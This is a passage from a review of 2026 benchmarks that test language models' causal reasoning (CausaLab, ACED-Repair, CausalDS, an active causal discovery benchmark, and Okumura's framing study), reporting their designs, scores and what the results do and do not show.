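*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction and causal structure separately. Each task is set in a simulated laboratory, where a hidden, randomly drawn causal model determines how the properties of crystals depend on one another. The language model receives records of earlier measurements, changes properties of one crystal, and then predicts the resonance frequency of a second crystal. At each step it also writes down its current estimate of the causal graph and the equation.

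With six variables and no interventions, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could combine observations with interventions, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but it identified causes much better, with an F1 score of 0.80.

The second crystal follows the same equations as the others, and the model is given all its properties except the frequency. If the equations are linear and there is no noise, the frequency is a weighted sum of the other properties plus a constant. With five other properties, six sufficiently varied records determine the weights and the constant, however the properties affect one another. The model can therefore predict a new crystal's frequency by fitting a formula. It would need the causal graph to predict what would happen if somebody changed one of that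 crystal's properties, so a test for a causal model needs to hold out interventions as well as new cases.

A model can also get worse at prediction without getting worse at identifying causal structure. Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations in four-variable tasks with quadratic ones and left the graphs unchanged. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, but the model recovered the graphs' arrows about as well as before.

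Models left about half of their interventions unused, and when they failed, their final hypothesis often contradicted data they had already collected. Telling GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%. A low score here therefore partly reflects poor research habits, which people with good causal knowledge can also have.

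### Repairing a system by experiment

The most demanding of these tests is ACED-Repair, part of *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In this test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre has dropped, and the language model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. It can choose from about 25 controls. Their names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is little help.

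Each system has one of nine causal structures, and each structure defeats a different kind of repair based on correlation alone. In one, for example, a confounder makes it look as if the model should turn a control up when it should turn it down. In another, a control improves the reported output but not the true one. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair that the researchers' own search could find:

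Benefit = (U(repair) − U(nothing)) ÷ (U(best repair) − U(nothing))

U is the average true output, which the model never sees. The model must also name the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates, and the direction in which each relevant control works. Chen and colleagues accept a solution only if both the repair and the explanation pass.

On 54 systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its solutions accepted, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models were below 4%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models in ACED-Query, the other part of the benchmark, where the question specifies which causal relation or decision to investigate. It could apparently use evidence to answer a causal question but was poor at deciding what to find out.

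Working repairs alone are weak evidence of causal understanding. GPT-6 Astra found one in 53% of the systems. A simple program with no causal graph, which ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them, found one in 51%. A language model could also succeed by trial and error.

The record of experiments supports this reading. Once a model had tried a repair that worked, it recommended that repair 95% of the time, so it usually had to recognise a success rather than predict one. GPT-6.1 Sol was a partial exception. In its first run, it tried a working repair in 44% of the 54 systems and recommended one in 50%, so it recommended an untested working repair in at least three systems. These cases resemble the held-out predictions that an informative test would need, but three is too few to support a conclusion.

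The explanations are better evidence. Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation of the cause. But poor record-keeping can also lead to an incorrect explanation, because at each turn the model saw only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%.

No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another. Repairing these systems requires a combination of changes that a model is unlikely to find by testing controls one at a time. They would therefore be a good test for causal models, but the simple programs and the language models both failed it.

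Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, also let language models choose interventions and then scored their graphs. The PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments got an F1 score of 42.7 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.6 for random graphs and 22.9 for GPT-5.4. The language models drew too many arrows, whereas the PC algorithm drew too few. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a first calibration of the benchmark, which it needs because random graphs score so well on it.

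### Knowing when the data cannot answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a causal question can't be answered from the available data. Each problem consists of a question, a table of simulated data and a story that describes a causal graph. The model can write and run programs to analyse the data. For some questions, the correct response is that the data can't answer them.

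In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which is unmeasured, affects both. The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome (erosion) only through the treatment (irrigation). One might try to use it to estimate the average effect of irrigation on erosion.

But suppose 40% of the farmers irrigate only if they get the subsidy and the other 60% never irrigate. Comparing farmers with and without the subsidy can reveal the effect of irrigation on the first group's land. The second group's land might respond differently, and it is never irrigated in the data. Without a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere, the average effect across all the farms is unknown.

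All 12 models in the study recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly. Their scores varied much more on questions with a right-or-wrong answer, including whether to answer at all. In a set of 100 tasks modelled on real data, GPT-6 Astra got 96.1% of these questions right and Google's small Gemma 4 26B got 59.2%. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could answer a question when they couldn't, usually because of an instrumental variable. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

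CausalDS usefully extends CLadder, whose questions all have answers, by including questions that cannot be answered. A solver that understands the graph, rather than just using it as a recipe for calculation, should notice when two causal models would fit the same data but give different results. But the story still supplies the graph, so CausalDS can show that a language model reasons well about a causal model it has read, and it reveals little about causal models the network already had.

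Leban and colleagues also repeated each task three times. Kimi K3, an open model, passed 82.4% of a fixed group of 34 right-or-wrong tasks at least once but only 52.9% every time. GPT-6 Astra passed 100% at least once and 94.1% every time. If a model gives different answers to the same question, one good run is poor evidence that it has a stable grasp of the problem, so researchers looking for a single causal graph behind its answers should repeat questions.

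### Causal caution in advice

A question's framing can also hide what a language model knows. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that use AI, each with a correlation that doesn't establish causation. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura gave each of four models every scenario ten times in an academic framing, with a request to examine the data logically, and ten times in an advisory framing, with a request for a recommendation to management.

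An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. In a second experiment, the models gave their advice and then got one more instruction, to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". The percentages of cautious answers were:

| | Academic framing | Advisory framing | Advice after the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
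| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Of the 35 cautious answers in the advisory framing, 34 came from a single scenario, in which the company asked how to decide whether to adopt AI. The other scenarios, which were mostly requests for help planning or justifying adoption that was already assumed, produced one cautious answer out of 200.

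Okumura concludes that the models could still be cautious and that the pressure to be helpful may have suppressed their caution. Their caution returned after one short instruction, which is good evidence that they had kept the ability. A benchmark that only collected advice would have badly underestimated what these models could say about confounding.

The second part is less certain because the academic prompt also told the models to consider causal relationships. The experiment therefore compares models told to think about causes with models given no such instruction, and the difference may have little to do with helpfulness. The grading also has limits. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them by hand, all from one model in the advisory framing, and agreed with Claude's scores in 90% of cases.

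To have a causal world model, a network must use the causal structure as well as contain it, so the low rates in the middle column matter as much as the recovery. A model that considers confounders only when somebody mentions causes has the knowledge but often gives advice without using it.

The high rates may also overstate what the models understand. None of the six scenarios contained enough evidence for a causal claim, so a model could have scored perfectly by repeating the same warning about confounders and control groups. Adding scenarios in which the company assigned AI to employees at random would expose such a model. A model that understood why the first firm's figures were unreliable should not warn about confounding in those scenarios.
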